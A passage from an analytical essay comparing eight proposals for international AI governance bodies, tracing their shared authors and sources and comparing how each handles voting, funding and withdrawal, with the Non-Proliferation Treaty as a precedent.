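- Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of Ho and colleagues' paper, had earlier proposed "regulatory markets" with Jack Clark of Anthropic. The consortium proposal builds on that idea.

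Four of the eight designs also share two sources. Ho and colleagues' scheme, Trager and colleagues' plan, MAGIC and the consortium all cite *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) and a paper by Yonadav Shavit on how to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Jade Leung, whom OpenAI thanks, wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with many other people, including five of the eleven who wrote Ho and colleagues' paper.

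The links between the other proposals are weaker. Kissinger had written a book on AI with Eric Schmidt, who later joined Suleyman in proposing a scientific panel. MAGIC shares no authors with the other seven designs.

It is therefore better to treat the compute-based thresholds or licences recommended in several of these texts as one research community's repeated argument than as independent discoveries. The argument may still be right. Overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field, and people thanked in a paper helped with it but did not necessarily agree with it. The shared authors did not always propose the same plan either, as Reuel's two very different designs show. Ho and colleagues had discussed early work in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so at least some of this thinking predates the rush of 2023.

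The classification has ties of its own, since Villalobos co-wrote Trager and colleagues' plan and Maas commented on the consortium proposal.

### Voting, money and leaving

Marcus and Reuel, OpenAI, Kissinger and Allison, and MAGIC's authors specify no voting rules, no budget and no terms for withdrawal. The other four designs fill in some of these details:

- **Ho and colleagues** suggest that member countries and development programmes could pay for the Frontier AI Collaborative, and that the Commission might approve key documents by consensus, as the IPCC does. They give no rules for leaving.
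- **Bremmer and Suleyman** give governments a final veto over policy, but do not say how governments would vote among themselves or who would pay. Leaving should be "costly", though they name no price.
- **Trager and colleagues** offer three ways to give powerful countries more influence: votes weighted by, for example, GDP, permanent seats on the board, or decisions by consensus. They choose none of these and do not say who would fund the organisation. They consider what might happen if an important country left, but set no procedure for leaving.
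- **Gruetzemacher and colleagues** discuss money in the most detail, without settling on a source. They note that CERN's richer members have occasionally tried to turn larger contributions into influence despite its equal votes, mostly without success. On withdrawal, they warn only that a research consortium can collapse when its biggest contributor leaves.

A short article can reasonably leave out a budget. Rules for withdrawal are harder to postpone, because before countries agree to join, they will want to know how they can leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. If an AI treaty had the same clause, the government in the pathogen case could give notice on the day the company began its five-month training run and be out of the treaty before the run ended.
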